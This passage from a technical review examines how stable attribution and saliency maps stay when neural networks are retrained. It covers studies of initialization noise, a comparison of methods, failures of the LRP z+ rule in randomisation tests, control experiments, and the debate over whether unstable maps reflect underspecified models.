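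### Initial weights and data order in image networks

In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of an image classifier's map comes from the randomness of training. For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ of a pool and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the pool. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

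$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert}{\lVert \sigma\rVert},$$

where the bars again stand for the length of a list of scores. Below 1, the noise is larger than the signal. This differs from the ratio that Bogaert and colleagues used for text, which compares variances and ignores the overall level of the average map.

The ratio is easier to interpret as a similarity between two individual maps. If the maps in a pool of $m$ models have similar lengths, their average cosine similarity is about

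$$\frac{S^2 - \frac{1}{m-1}}{S^2+1}.$$

In one test, Woerl and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from the same initial weights, so only the random choices during training differed. The ratio for gradient maps was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initial weights also varied. With 30 networks, as in their main experiments, these ratios correspond to similarities of about 0.39 and 0.30. Fixing the initial weights made the maps somewhat more alike, but most of the variation remained.

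The training algorithm mattered about as much. Woerl and colleagues' main ResNet18 experiment used a fast training schedule and had a ratio of 0.589 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With a slower, more conventional schedule, the ratio was 0.79. They treat the two results as alike because both ratios are below 1, but the similarity rises from about 0.23 to 0.36.

Wang, Siskind and Wang (*Great Minds Think Alike*, 2024) also used gradient maps and separated the two sources more fully. They trained networks from two fixed sets of initial weights, using many different data orders for each set.

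| Initial weights | Order of the data | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 0.0753 |
| Different | Same | 0.0758 |
| Same, from seed 0 | Different | 0.0879 |
| Same, from seed 1 | Different | 0.0855 |

Using the same order of training examples made the maps hardly any more similar when the initial weights differed. Using the same initial weights with different orders made them slightly more similar, and the two sets of initial weights gave similar results. Two runs that share both, with no other randomness, would produce identical networks and a similarity of 1, so the effects of the two sources aren't additive. Changing either one is enough to change these maps almost completely.

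This may be why Watson and colleagues found similarly low consistency whether they changed the seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate. It also limits what we can conclude from Apicella and colleagues' ranking. Even if initial weights have the largest effect on average, the order of the data alone may still make the maps unreliable. Wang and colleagues expect the initial weights to matter less and the order to matter more as training continues, which fits the estimate for weight decay above.

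### Noise by attribution method

Woerl and colleagues also compared the gradient with six other methods, using pools of 30 networks. They tested VGG19, ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. They calculated Grad-CAM at the top of the network and at an intermediate layer, and applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients. The last column below shows the ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette, converted with the formula above.

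| Method | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | ResNet18 on Imagenette | Approximate similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 3.171 | 2.363 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.253 | 1.171 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.577 | 0.744 | 0.695 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.470 | 0.878 | 0.681 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.27 |
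| Gradient | 0.435 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.10 |

Only Grad-CAM ever had a ratio above 1. Its maps are coarse, which helps in any pixel-by-pixel comparison, and the more detailed intermediate-layer version was noisier. SHAP was the noisiest in all six combinations. A pool of 30 unrelated maps would still have a ratio of just under 0.2, because random scores do not cancel out entirely in the average. SHAP's lowest ratio, 0.252, is close to that level and corresponds to a similarity of only 0.03.

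Some of the noise in SHAP and LIME may come from their random sampling, unless their seeds were fixed. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may also seem noisy because it picks out exactly what each network uses, and so reveals more of the differences between networks. They did not test LRP.

A low ratio could mean that the maps differ in fine speckle or in the part of the object they mark, so Woerl and colleagues looked for examples with large differences. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area marked by a single network's gradient barely overlapped the area marked by the average map. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that large changes occur but not how often. They also calculated structural similarity for four images and obtained a similar ranking of the methods, except that LIME did worse.

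### Network size

Woerl and colleagues varied the design of small networks on Fashion-MNIST, training 20 networks of each design. Gradient maps became less noisy when they added filters to each layer, up to 128, and noisier when they added layers, up to four. ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each small area, also increased the noise considerably. The simplest networks, whose training error has a single minimum, had the least noisy maps. These maps still had some noise, probably because training stopped before reaching the exact minimum.

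Wang and colleagues studied the effect of width on a larger scale. They used two convolutional architectures and two ResNets, in five widths, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, with 100 networks of each kind. Gradient maps of the same image generally became more alike as the networks became wider. Untrained networks had a similarity of about 0, so the architecture alone did not make the maps agree. The trend also held for vision transformers, although their maps varied more, and for other learning rates, mini-batch sizes and training algorithms. As an exception to the trend, similarity had another peak among very narrow networks on the harder data sets.

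They also found something odd. A narrow network's map resembled a wide network's map more than it resembled the map of another narrow network with the same architecture. They explain this with the hypothesis that networks of all widths scatter around one shared mean direction, and that wide networks stay closer to it. Let $\rho(k_1,k_2)$ be the average cosine similarity between maps from networks of widths $k_1$ and $k_2$. If the mean directions are the same, then

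$$\rho(k_1,k_2) \approx \sqrt{\rho(k_1,k_1)\,\rho(k_2,k_2)}.$$

Suppose two narrow networks have an average similarity of 0.04 and two wide ones have 0.25. A narrow and a wide network then have a similarity of 0.10, which is higher than the similarity between two narrow ones.

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient directions of 100 networks of each kind. Within one type of architecture, the averages for different widths and depths had cosine similarities close to 1. This supports the hypothesis, because averages from different kinds of network agree this closely only if their mean directions are similar. For networks of the same kind, two averages of 100 maps would reach a similarity of 0.89 even if individual maps had a similarity of only 0.075.

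They also checked whether the maps scatter evenly around the mean direction. They trained 1,000 convolutional networks and, for each of 1,000 test images, sorted the gradients into ten groups by their distance from the mean. The average direction of each group had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the overall mean. This rules out some lopsided distributions, but two equally large families of maps on opposite sides of the mean would pass the same test.

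It is less clear what the shared direction represents. Wang and colleagues first call it a property of the architecture and later say that it reflects the data set more than any single model. Their comparisons support the first description better, because the averages agreed most closely within the same type of architecture. The evidence also covers only gradients for small images. Wider networks also had lower test errors, so part of the trend may come from better predictions rather than width itself.

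### Retraining only the last layers

Researchers often reuse a pretrained network and train only a small new part on top, called the head. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) did this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used 1,367 images and six pretrained networks, and trained ten heads for each network. The heads differed in their initial weights and in how the images were split between training and validation.

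The table shows how similar the maps of one test image were across the ten heads. IoU measures the overlap between the maps' top 5% of pixels, and unrelated maps would average about 0.03.

| Pretrained network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU | LIME correlation | LIME IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
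| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

These correlations are much higher than the similarities of fully retrained networks. The main reason is probably that all ten heads received the same features, as in Crawford and colleagues' experiment with faces. Grad-CAM could only reweight the same feature maps. A new head could still noticeably change which region ranked as most important. DenseNet161's IoU of 0.41 means that two maps shared only about 58% of their top pixels, although the predictions of its ten versions correlated at 0.90. EfficientNetB3 had the lowest scores for LIME and the second lowest for Grad-CAM, although the paper's summary describes it as particularly stable.

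Before computing the Grad-CAM maps, the researchers removed, for each head, feature channels that worsened its predictions on the test images. This may have made the maps less alike, since the ten heads could lose different channels, but adjusting all ten to the same images may also have made the maps more alike.

Changing the pretrained network had a much larger effect. To compare two networks, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten Grad-CAM maps, which removes much of the variation between heads. The correlations between networks were still only low to moderate. They were also low for LIME. For a method that masks small patches of pixels, they were near zero except between the two VGG networks (0.35).

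The VGG networks also show that models can have stable maps while using the wrong information. After the researchers accounted for image-quality ratings, VGG predictions were almost uncorrelated with authenticity. Yet their Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, so the ten heads relied on very similar evidence that had little to do with authenticity.

### Text classifiers with different heads

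*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares maps from pairs of text classifiers that were trained from the same pretrained Transformer and differed only in the initial weights of the layers on top. It uses four data sets, including film reviews and short biographies, and only texts for which both classifiers predicted the same class. The table gives the IoU of the top 25% of words or word fragments, averaged over the data sets. Unrelated maps would average about 0.14.

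| Transformer | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa with half as many layers. Their maps were more stable with all four methods, although their accuracy was about the same. This agrees with the finding that extra layers make image gradients noisier. But compression doesn't only change depth, so depth may not be the only reason.

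Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with a model they describe as untrained, although it kept the trained classifier's Transformer and only its top layers had random weights. For the gradient, the average IoU was 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.68 between two trained classifiers. For SHAP, it was 0.29, compared with 0.65 between two trained classifiers. The high gradient score may therefore come from the shared Transformer.

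Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in text causes some of the instability. A film review may contain several words of praise, any one of which identifies it as positive, so two classifiers can rely on different ones. Scoring whole sentences could help if those words are in the same sentence. *More Than Words* (2021) compared two classifiers with different initial weights and found that the top 25% of sentences were identical in 53% of cases. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because in a text of four sentences the top 25% is a single sentence, and two random choices would match a quarter of the time. For some combinations of data set and method, sentence scores were no more stable than word scores.

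Pretraining has its own random elements, and their effect can't be seen when all classifiers start from the same pretrained model. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) therefore used ten BERT models pretrained from different initial weights. The paper's own method, ALTI, tracks how each layer mixes information from different words. ALTI maps agreed better across the ten models than gradient-based maps did.

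The same random changes can also affect the maps of some classes more than others. Loncour and colleagues found that maps for news articles and opinion pieces differed in stability, even though they came from the same French models.

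## Maps that are stable because they ignore the model

A map can be perfectly stable after retraining because the method that produces it does not use the model. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness using only the photograph. Its maps therefore get a MeGe of 1, but they do not explain any prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps of Inception v3, an image classifier, with the output of an edge detector and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. Edges often lie on the object in the photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to use the object may think that the highlighted edges show what the network relied on.

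Genuine attribution methods can also mark edges, even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one random filter across the image, applies ReLU and sums the results. Take a row of pixels (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5) and a filter that computes $2x_{i-1} + x_i - 2x_{i+1}$ at each position. The result is positive where neighbouring pixels are equal and negative at the two pixels beside the step, where ReLU sets it to zero. The gradient for the six middle pixels is therefore (1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1), which differs from 1 only near the step. Another random filter would give different numbers, but the gradient would still have the same value across the flat stretches and could differ only near the step.

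Methods that multiply by the input tend to mark bright pixels, as Sundararajan and Taly's test with random vectors showed. If the gradients in a pool are independent random numbers with the same spread at every pixel, the mean of many unsigned gradient-times-input maps is proportional to the brightness of the image. The individual maps will then tend to correlate with the mean map, even though the networks share nothing.

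### Randomising the weights or the labels

Parameter randomisation tests show whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomise the trained weights layer by layer, from the output layer downwards. In another version, they randomise a single layer and leave the others trained, which isolates that layer's influence.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues first concluded, in the short report *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks give similar maps. They suspected that the architecture was responsible, because even random convolutional filters respond to simple structures in an image. Their fuller study, which replaced this report, found clear differences between methods.

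The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. On handwritten digits, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape, so an analyst could mistake them for maps of a working classifier.

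Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the weight test to LRP with the z⁺ rule and to DeepLIFT, among others.

| Method | Map after randomising the later layers | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes clearly | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, although its SSIM stays high | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Adebayo and colleagues |
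| DeepLIFT | Changes clearly | Sixt and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Both |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | Hardly changes, apart from an occasional reversal of all signs | Sixt and colleagues |

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers they randomised. This was partly because of a bug in the code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. Without it, the maps still barely depend on the later layers, which produce the final decision.

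The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing is not sufficient, because a map of pure random noise also changes completely and would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test to a new image classifier, and Sarpong and Commey list failing it as the typical weakness of methods that modify the backward pass, giving guided backpropagation as their example.

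### Why the z⁺ rule loses the class

The reason lies in how the z⁺ rule passes relevance down. At each layer it multiplies the relevance from the layer above by a matrix,

$$R^{(l)} = Z_l\, R^{(l+1)} .$$

Each column of $Z_l$ lists the shares that one neuron in the upper layer passes to the neurons below. No share is negative, and by conservation each column adds up to 1.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). A researcher explains one class by starting with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the other class by starting with all of it on the second.

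| Layers passed | Start (1, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. After 16 layers, about four billionths of it would remain, and nobody could tell from the map which class it was meant to explain.

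The product of the three matrices has the columns (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444), which are nearly the same. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector $c$ has rank one, and we can write it as $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c .$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so changing the starting class can scale the whole map or reverse its sign, but cannot move relevance from one place to another.

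Real networks have a different matrix in each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product still approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces vectors inside that cone, and the cone narrows until only one direction is left. The narrowing takes longer in convolutional layers, where distant neurons share few or no inputs.

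To measure the effect, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and tracked the cosine similarity between them as they were propagated back through the earlier layers. In the two-neuron example, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.84 after one layer and 0.999 after three. In a real network with six layers, the z⁺ rule typically brought the similarity to within a millionth of 1. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

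The shares depend on the activations and weights, so a z⁺ map still changes with the image and with what the early layers have learned. This makes it more informative than an edge detector. But if researchers retrained only the last layers, as Crawford and colleagues did with face networks, z⁺ maps would be stable almost regardless of what those layers learned. If Eitel and Ritter used this rule, it could also explain some of LRP's high repeatability in their experiment.

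The argument also suggests another possible explanation for the Alzheimer's maps. Böhle and colleagues used the z⁺ rule, and a rule that mostly rescales one pattern could by itself highlight the same regions in misclassified healthy people as in patients, but with weaker relevance. Sixt and colleagues think this flaw in the rule may not matter much for this task, because local tissue loss already predicts the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence.

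### LRP rules that keep the class

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Suppose the columns are (1.3, −0.3) and (−0.4, 1.4), each of which also adds up to 1. Each layer multiplies the difference between the two starting vectors by 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.7, so after three layers the difference is 4.9 times as large. With non-negative shares that add up to 1, this factor cannot exceed 1.

The basic rule keeps the signs of all contributions, and its maps did not converge in Sixt and colleagues' tests. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the epsilon rule as a slightly modified gradient times input. The epsilon rule's maps should not converge either, because the gradient doesn't have this problem. Both rules preserve information about the class, but their maps are noisier and still reproduce the bright parts of the input.

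The alpha-beta rule with β above 0 also has negative shares, but they are often too weak to keep the maps from converging. The maps still converged with the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. The gamma rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem.

Composites help only in part. Sixt and colleagues tested one that used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, followed in the backward pass by an averaging step that gives every position the same relevance vector, so the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole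 image.

Subtracting the map of the other classes from the map of the explained class makes the remaining differences visible but does not stop the convergence. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative relevance influence each other as they propagate back through the network. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative relevance causes the convergence.

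### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues argue that randomising a network from the top down is a poor way to rank methods. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one and measured how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found important regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did, even though both methods do badly in the randomisation test.

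Binder and colleagues explain this partly by the advantage that noisy maps have in such comparisons. They also show that a partly randomised network can still work much like the original. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of the relevance went through the skip connection. A faithful map should stay similar when the network still works in a similar way.

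Trained lower layers also limit how much the map can change. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake relevant. Strong activations are likely to remain influential too. Suppose a neuron receives 10 strong activations, each 5 times as large as any of 40 weak ones, through random weights drawn from a bell curve around zero. When the strong activations make a positive total contribution, the chance that the weak ones together exceed it is at most

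$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{40/10}}\right) \approx 0.12 .$$

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these methods differently in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that in a random network with one wide hidden layer, guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and related methods approximately reproduce the input. The network's random filters point evenly in all directions. ReLU switches off those that point away from the input, and the methods discard negative terms during the backward pass. The remaining filters lie evenly around the input's direction, so their sum points along it. If the methods kept the negative terms, these would largely cancel the positive ones. They conclude that the maps show which input information the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes to the score.

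These objections weaken the case for using the test to rank methods. A method whose maps have an SSIM of 0.3 after randomisation is not necessarily better than one whose maps have an SSIM of 0.5, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on the maps. They do not dispute that changing the weights should change the map if it changes the predictions.

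Despite these objections, the z⁺ rule still produces nearly identical maps for two classes whose scores differ. Skip connections and surviving activations can't explain this, because comparing the two maps leaves the trained network intact. The rule can still do well in occlusion tests because ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and covering it lowers the score whether the map explains that class or marks the object for every class. Zheng and colleagues' interpretation doesn't help a stability study, because two maps that both reproduce the input will agree even if the networks have little in common.

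### Combining consistency and sensitivity

Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, a benchmark from 2023, reward maps that stay the same when they should and change when they should. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps of an image and an altered copy for which the model's prediction stays the same. If the alteration is a flip, rotation or shift, they reverse it in the second map before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM in cases where the prediction changes, either because of the alteration or because they use an earlier version of the model, saved during training. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

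$$\mathrm{COSE} = 100 \cdot \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} .$$

A very stable map still scores low if it is insensitive. A map with a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.05 scores only 9.5, whereas one with 0.65 for both scores 65.

The study tested seven attribution methods on eight models and five image data sets. BlurIG and Guided IG are versions of integrated gradients. BlurIG gradually blurs the image instead of darkening it, and Guided IG changes the least influential pixels first.

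| Method | Overall COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66 |
| BlurIG | 63.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33 |
| LIME | 60.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94 |
| Guided IG | 54.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59 |

Grad-CAM scored highest in 65% of the 40 combinations of model and data set, but its overall lead is small. For a ResNet50 on photographs of 200 bird species, it scored 44.01 and came sixth, well behind integrated gradients at 60.05. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas miss the small differences between species. For every method, maps of transformers scored higher on average than maps of convolutional networks.

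The way they calculate SSIM also affects these scores. They give the two constants as 0.01 and 0.03 for maps with values from 0 to 1. If two unrelated maps have the same mean and a variance of 0.01 each, a plausible variance for a mostly dark map, their SSIM is 0.03/(0.02 + 0.03) = 0.6. Such maps would seem fairly consistent and not very sensitive even if they were random.

COSE compares models from different stages of one training run and measures consistency on altered images, so it does not measure retraining stability. It also leaves out LRP and guided backpropagation, the methods for which insensitivity is the main concern. But a retraining study could use the same principle by comparing how similar maps are between runs with how similar they are after changes that ought to alter them.

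### Controls for a stability study

An untrained model is the most direct control. A researcher computes maps of the same inputs from several untrained networks with the same architecture, then compares them with one another and with the trained networks' maps. If two untrained networks agree as well as two trained ones do, the image and the architecture are enough to explain the agreement. If a trained network's map matches an untrained network's, training has hardly affected it. XRAI did badly in this comparison on Arun and colleagues' chest X-rays. Every layer of the untrained network has to be random, which was not true of Zafar and colleagues' "untrained" text classifiers because they kept a trained Transformer.

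Comparing the maps for two classes shows whether they explain the prediction or just the image. The researcher computes both maps from the same trained network and the same input. A photograph with a cat and a dog is a good choice, because the two maps should highlight different animals. If they are as alike as maps of one class from two training runs, stability across runs is little evidence that the maps show why the network predicts either class. This control doesn't work for a network with a single output for "patient or healthy", because the map for "healthy" is the map for "patient" with the signs reversed.

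The input alone provides the third control. The researcher compares each map with the image's brightness and with the output of an edge detector, neither of which uses a network. A partial correlation can then remove the agreement that these account for. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between two models' maps, and $r_{ae}$ and $r_{be}$ are their correlations with the edge map, it is

$$r_{ab\cdot e} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ae}\,r_{be}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ae}^2)(1-r_{be}^2)}} .$$

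Two maps that correlate at 0.7 with each other and each at 0.8 with the edge map have a partial correlation of only 0.17 after controlling for the edge map. This correction can be too strict, because it also removes genuine agreement when the network really uses edges.

The controls detect different problems, as these invented similarities show:

| Map | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model | Two classes | Map and edge detector |
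|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depends on the early layers but not on the class | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Depends on the model and the class | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Very noisy | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The maps in the second and third rows are equally stable after retraining, and the comparison with an untrained model barely distinguishes them. Only the comparison between classes shows that the map in the second row does not explain the prediction.

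## Whether a map that changes on retraining is a fault

Suppose a model has to predict a temperature from two thermometers that always show the same value. A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is then perfectly accurate whenever its weights add up to 1. One training run ends with the weights (0.9, 0.1) and the next with (0.1, 0.9). For the input (1, 1), both models output 1, but each model's map equals its weights, so the two maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.22. Neither map is wrong, because setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the first model's output by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, which matches the maps.

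A map can stay the same after retraining just because it is insensitive, which is a problem, but it is less clear whether the changes in these two maps are a fault.

### The case for calling it a fault

Watson and colleagues argue that users need a medical model to learn the causal relationships that doctors learn through experience, and that a change unrelated to the task, such as a new random seed, should not affect those relationships. They add that users do not expect a small update to a model to change its explanations.

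To see what changes, they overlaid the differences between two networks' SHAP maps on three randomly chosen chest X-rays. Some differences were in the lungs and heart, which suggested to them that the networks had learned different parts of the medical evidence. Others were in the background, which suggested that each network had also picked up its own spurious correlations. They consider both kinds of difference undesirable.

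Fel and colleagues reach a similar position from the theory of generalisation. They call a learning algorithm stable if removing one training example hardly changes the result, and they apply the same idea to explanations. Evidence that holds for many images should still appear in the map when one image is removed from the training data. They don't think faithfulness alone is enough, since even a bad model can have faithful maps.

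A network can learn to use the wrong evidence every time it is retrained, which weakens this argument's premise that stability is a sign that the evidence belongs to the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In such data the marks predict the diagnosis so well that the most accurate network has to use them, so its maps could point to the ink after every run. Watson and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by the metal tokens in their X-rays, and this shortcut could be just as stable.

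The argument also assumes that there is only one set of evidence to find, which can be false outside toy examples. In genetics, a polygenic risk score is usually a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British people, but a map of any one score could give relevance only to the variants it included.

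Choosing the variants by a fixed rule would make the maps more stable, but it would not show that the chosen variants cause the trait. Among British people, the rule in PLINK, a popular genetics program, gave slightly better predictions than random choices. Among people outside that population, it did no better than the other scores. Accuracy in one group was only weakly correlated with accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

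### The case against

The opposing argument is that an attribution map describes one model, so it should differ wherever the models differ. The thermometer map, for example, would be wrong about the new model if it stayed at (0.9, 0.1) after retraining. Watson and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they blame the instability on the networks' training rather than on the attribution methods.

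This can explain unstable maps only if equally accurate models differ in substance, and D'Amour and colleagues provide good evidence that they do. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data from the same source. These models form a near-optimal set, and small chance differences in training determine which one a researcher gets.

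In one study, 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would be more accurate on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two networks gave different labels 16% of the time.

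Their experiment with language models is closer to a test of what the models rely on. They trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Yet the models were almost equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others. A map that gave the word "woman" the same relevance in every model would not show this difference.

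Such differences may not matter to a user. The two thermometer models give different outputs only when the thermometers disagree, as with the input (1, 0), for which they output 0.9 and 0.1. If the thermometers never disagree, the models are interchangeable, and a user may reasonably object to different explanations.

SHAP can support either position, depending on how it replaces an absent feature. Suppose the average temperature is zero. If SHAP replaces an absent reading with the average, it gives the two models the maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If it uses the value expected from the other thermometer's reading, it gives both models (0.5, 0.5). That map is stable, but SHAP would also give it to a model with weights (1, 0), which ignores the second thermometer.

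The difference matters if a thermometer breaks. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar case among ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Two of them differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning. Their predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for the four camera types in the training data, but not for a fifth type absent from that data.

### Two questions and four outcomes

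The two sides ask different questions. One side asks about the data, such as which parts of a brain scan indicate Alzheimer's disease. A single network's map is only one of those that training could have produced, so a change after retraining is a reason to doubt it. The other side asks about a particular model, such as what a hospital's network used for a particular patient. A retrained network's map is irrelevant to that question because the hospital never installed that network.

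Re Depaolini and Hasson want to know which cues people use to judge whether an image is authentic. They consider consistent maps necessary, but not sufficient, for drawing conclusions about those cues. They also found that instability can be informative. For two of their six networks, maps were more consistent for images that people rated as more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25. They suggest that these images contain evidence that every run picks up, while for less authentic images, different runs may rely on different features.

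An explanation that changes after an update can still be a serious problem for a patient or a loan applicant. But if the map is faithful, the problem is in the model or the decision to update it, and forcing the map to stay the same would only hide the problem.

To judge the attribution method, we need to know whether the models differ as well as whether their maps do. We say that two models behave alike on an input if the same changes to that input would change their outputs by the same amounts.

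| | Maps agree | Maps differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason alike | Correct | Error: the method adds differences of its own |
| Models reason differently | Error: the method misses a real difference | Correct |

A stability score only measures how often the maps agree. Suppose the models reason alike in 40 of 100 pairs. A perfect method produces agreeing maps for only those 40 pairs. Another method produces agreeing maps for 40 of the 60 pairs that reason differently, and for no others. Both methods score 40%, but the second is wrong about 80 pairs.

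By this definition, the thermometer models reason differently if we consider every possible change to the input, but alike if we consider only changes in which both readings move together. Researchers therefore have to state which changes they are considering before they can call an unstable map an error.

### Finding out which outcome applies

Comparing activations seems the most direct way to tell whether two networks process inputs similarly. Neurons can swap roles between training runs, so researchers use comparisons that do not depend on the order of the neurons. SVCCA, which Watson and colleagues used, finds combinations of neurons in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured how similar a network's activations were for every pair of images, then correlated these similarities between versions of the network with retrained heads.

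By this measure, the versions of VGG16 were the least alike of the six networks, at 0.64, while those of EfficientNetB3 scored 0.82. Yet VGG16's Grad-CAM maps were much more stable than EfficientNetB3's. Taken at face value, these results mean that Grad-CAM failed to show real differences between the VGG16 versions and showed some false ones between the EfficientNetB3 versions. But Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that activations can vary in ways that do not affect the output, so the VGG16 versions may have reached their outputs in similar ways. Rationale consistency has the same weakness because it relies on distances between activations.

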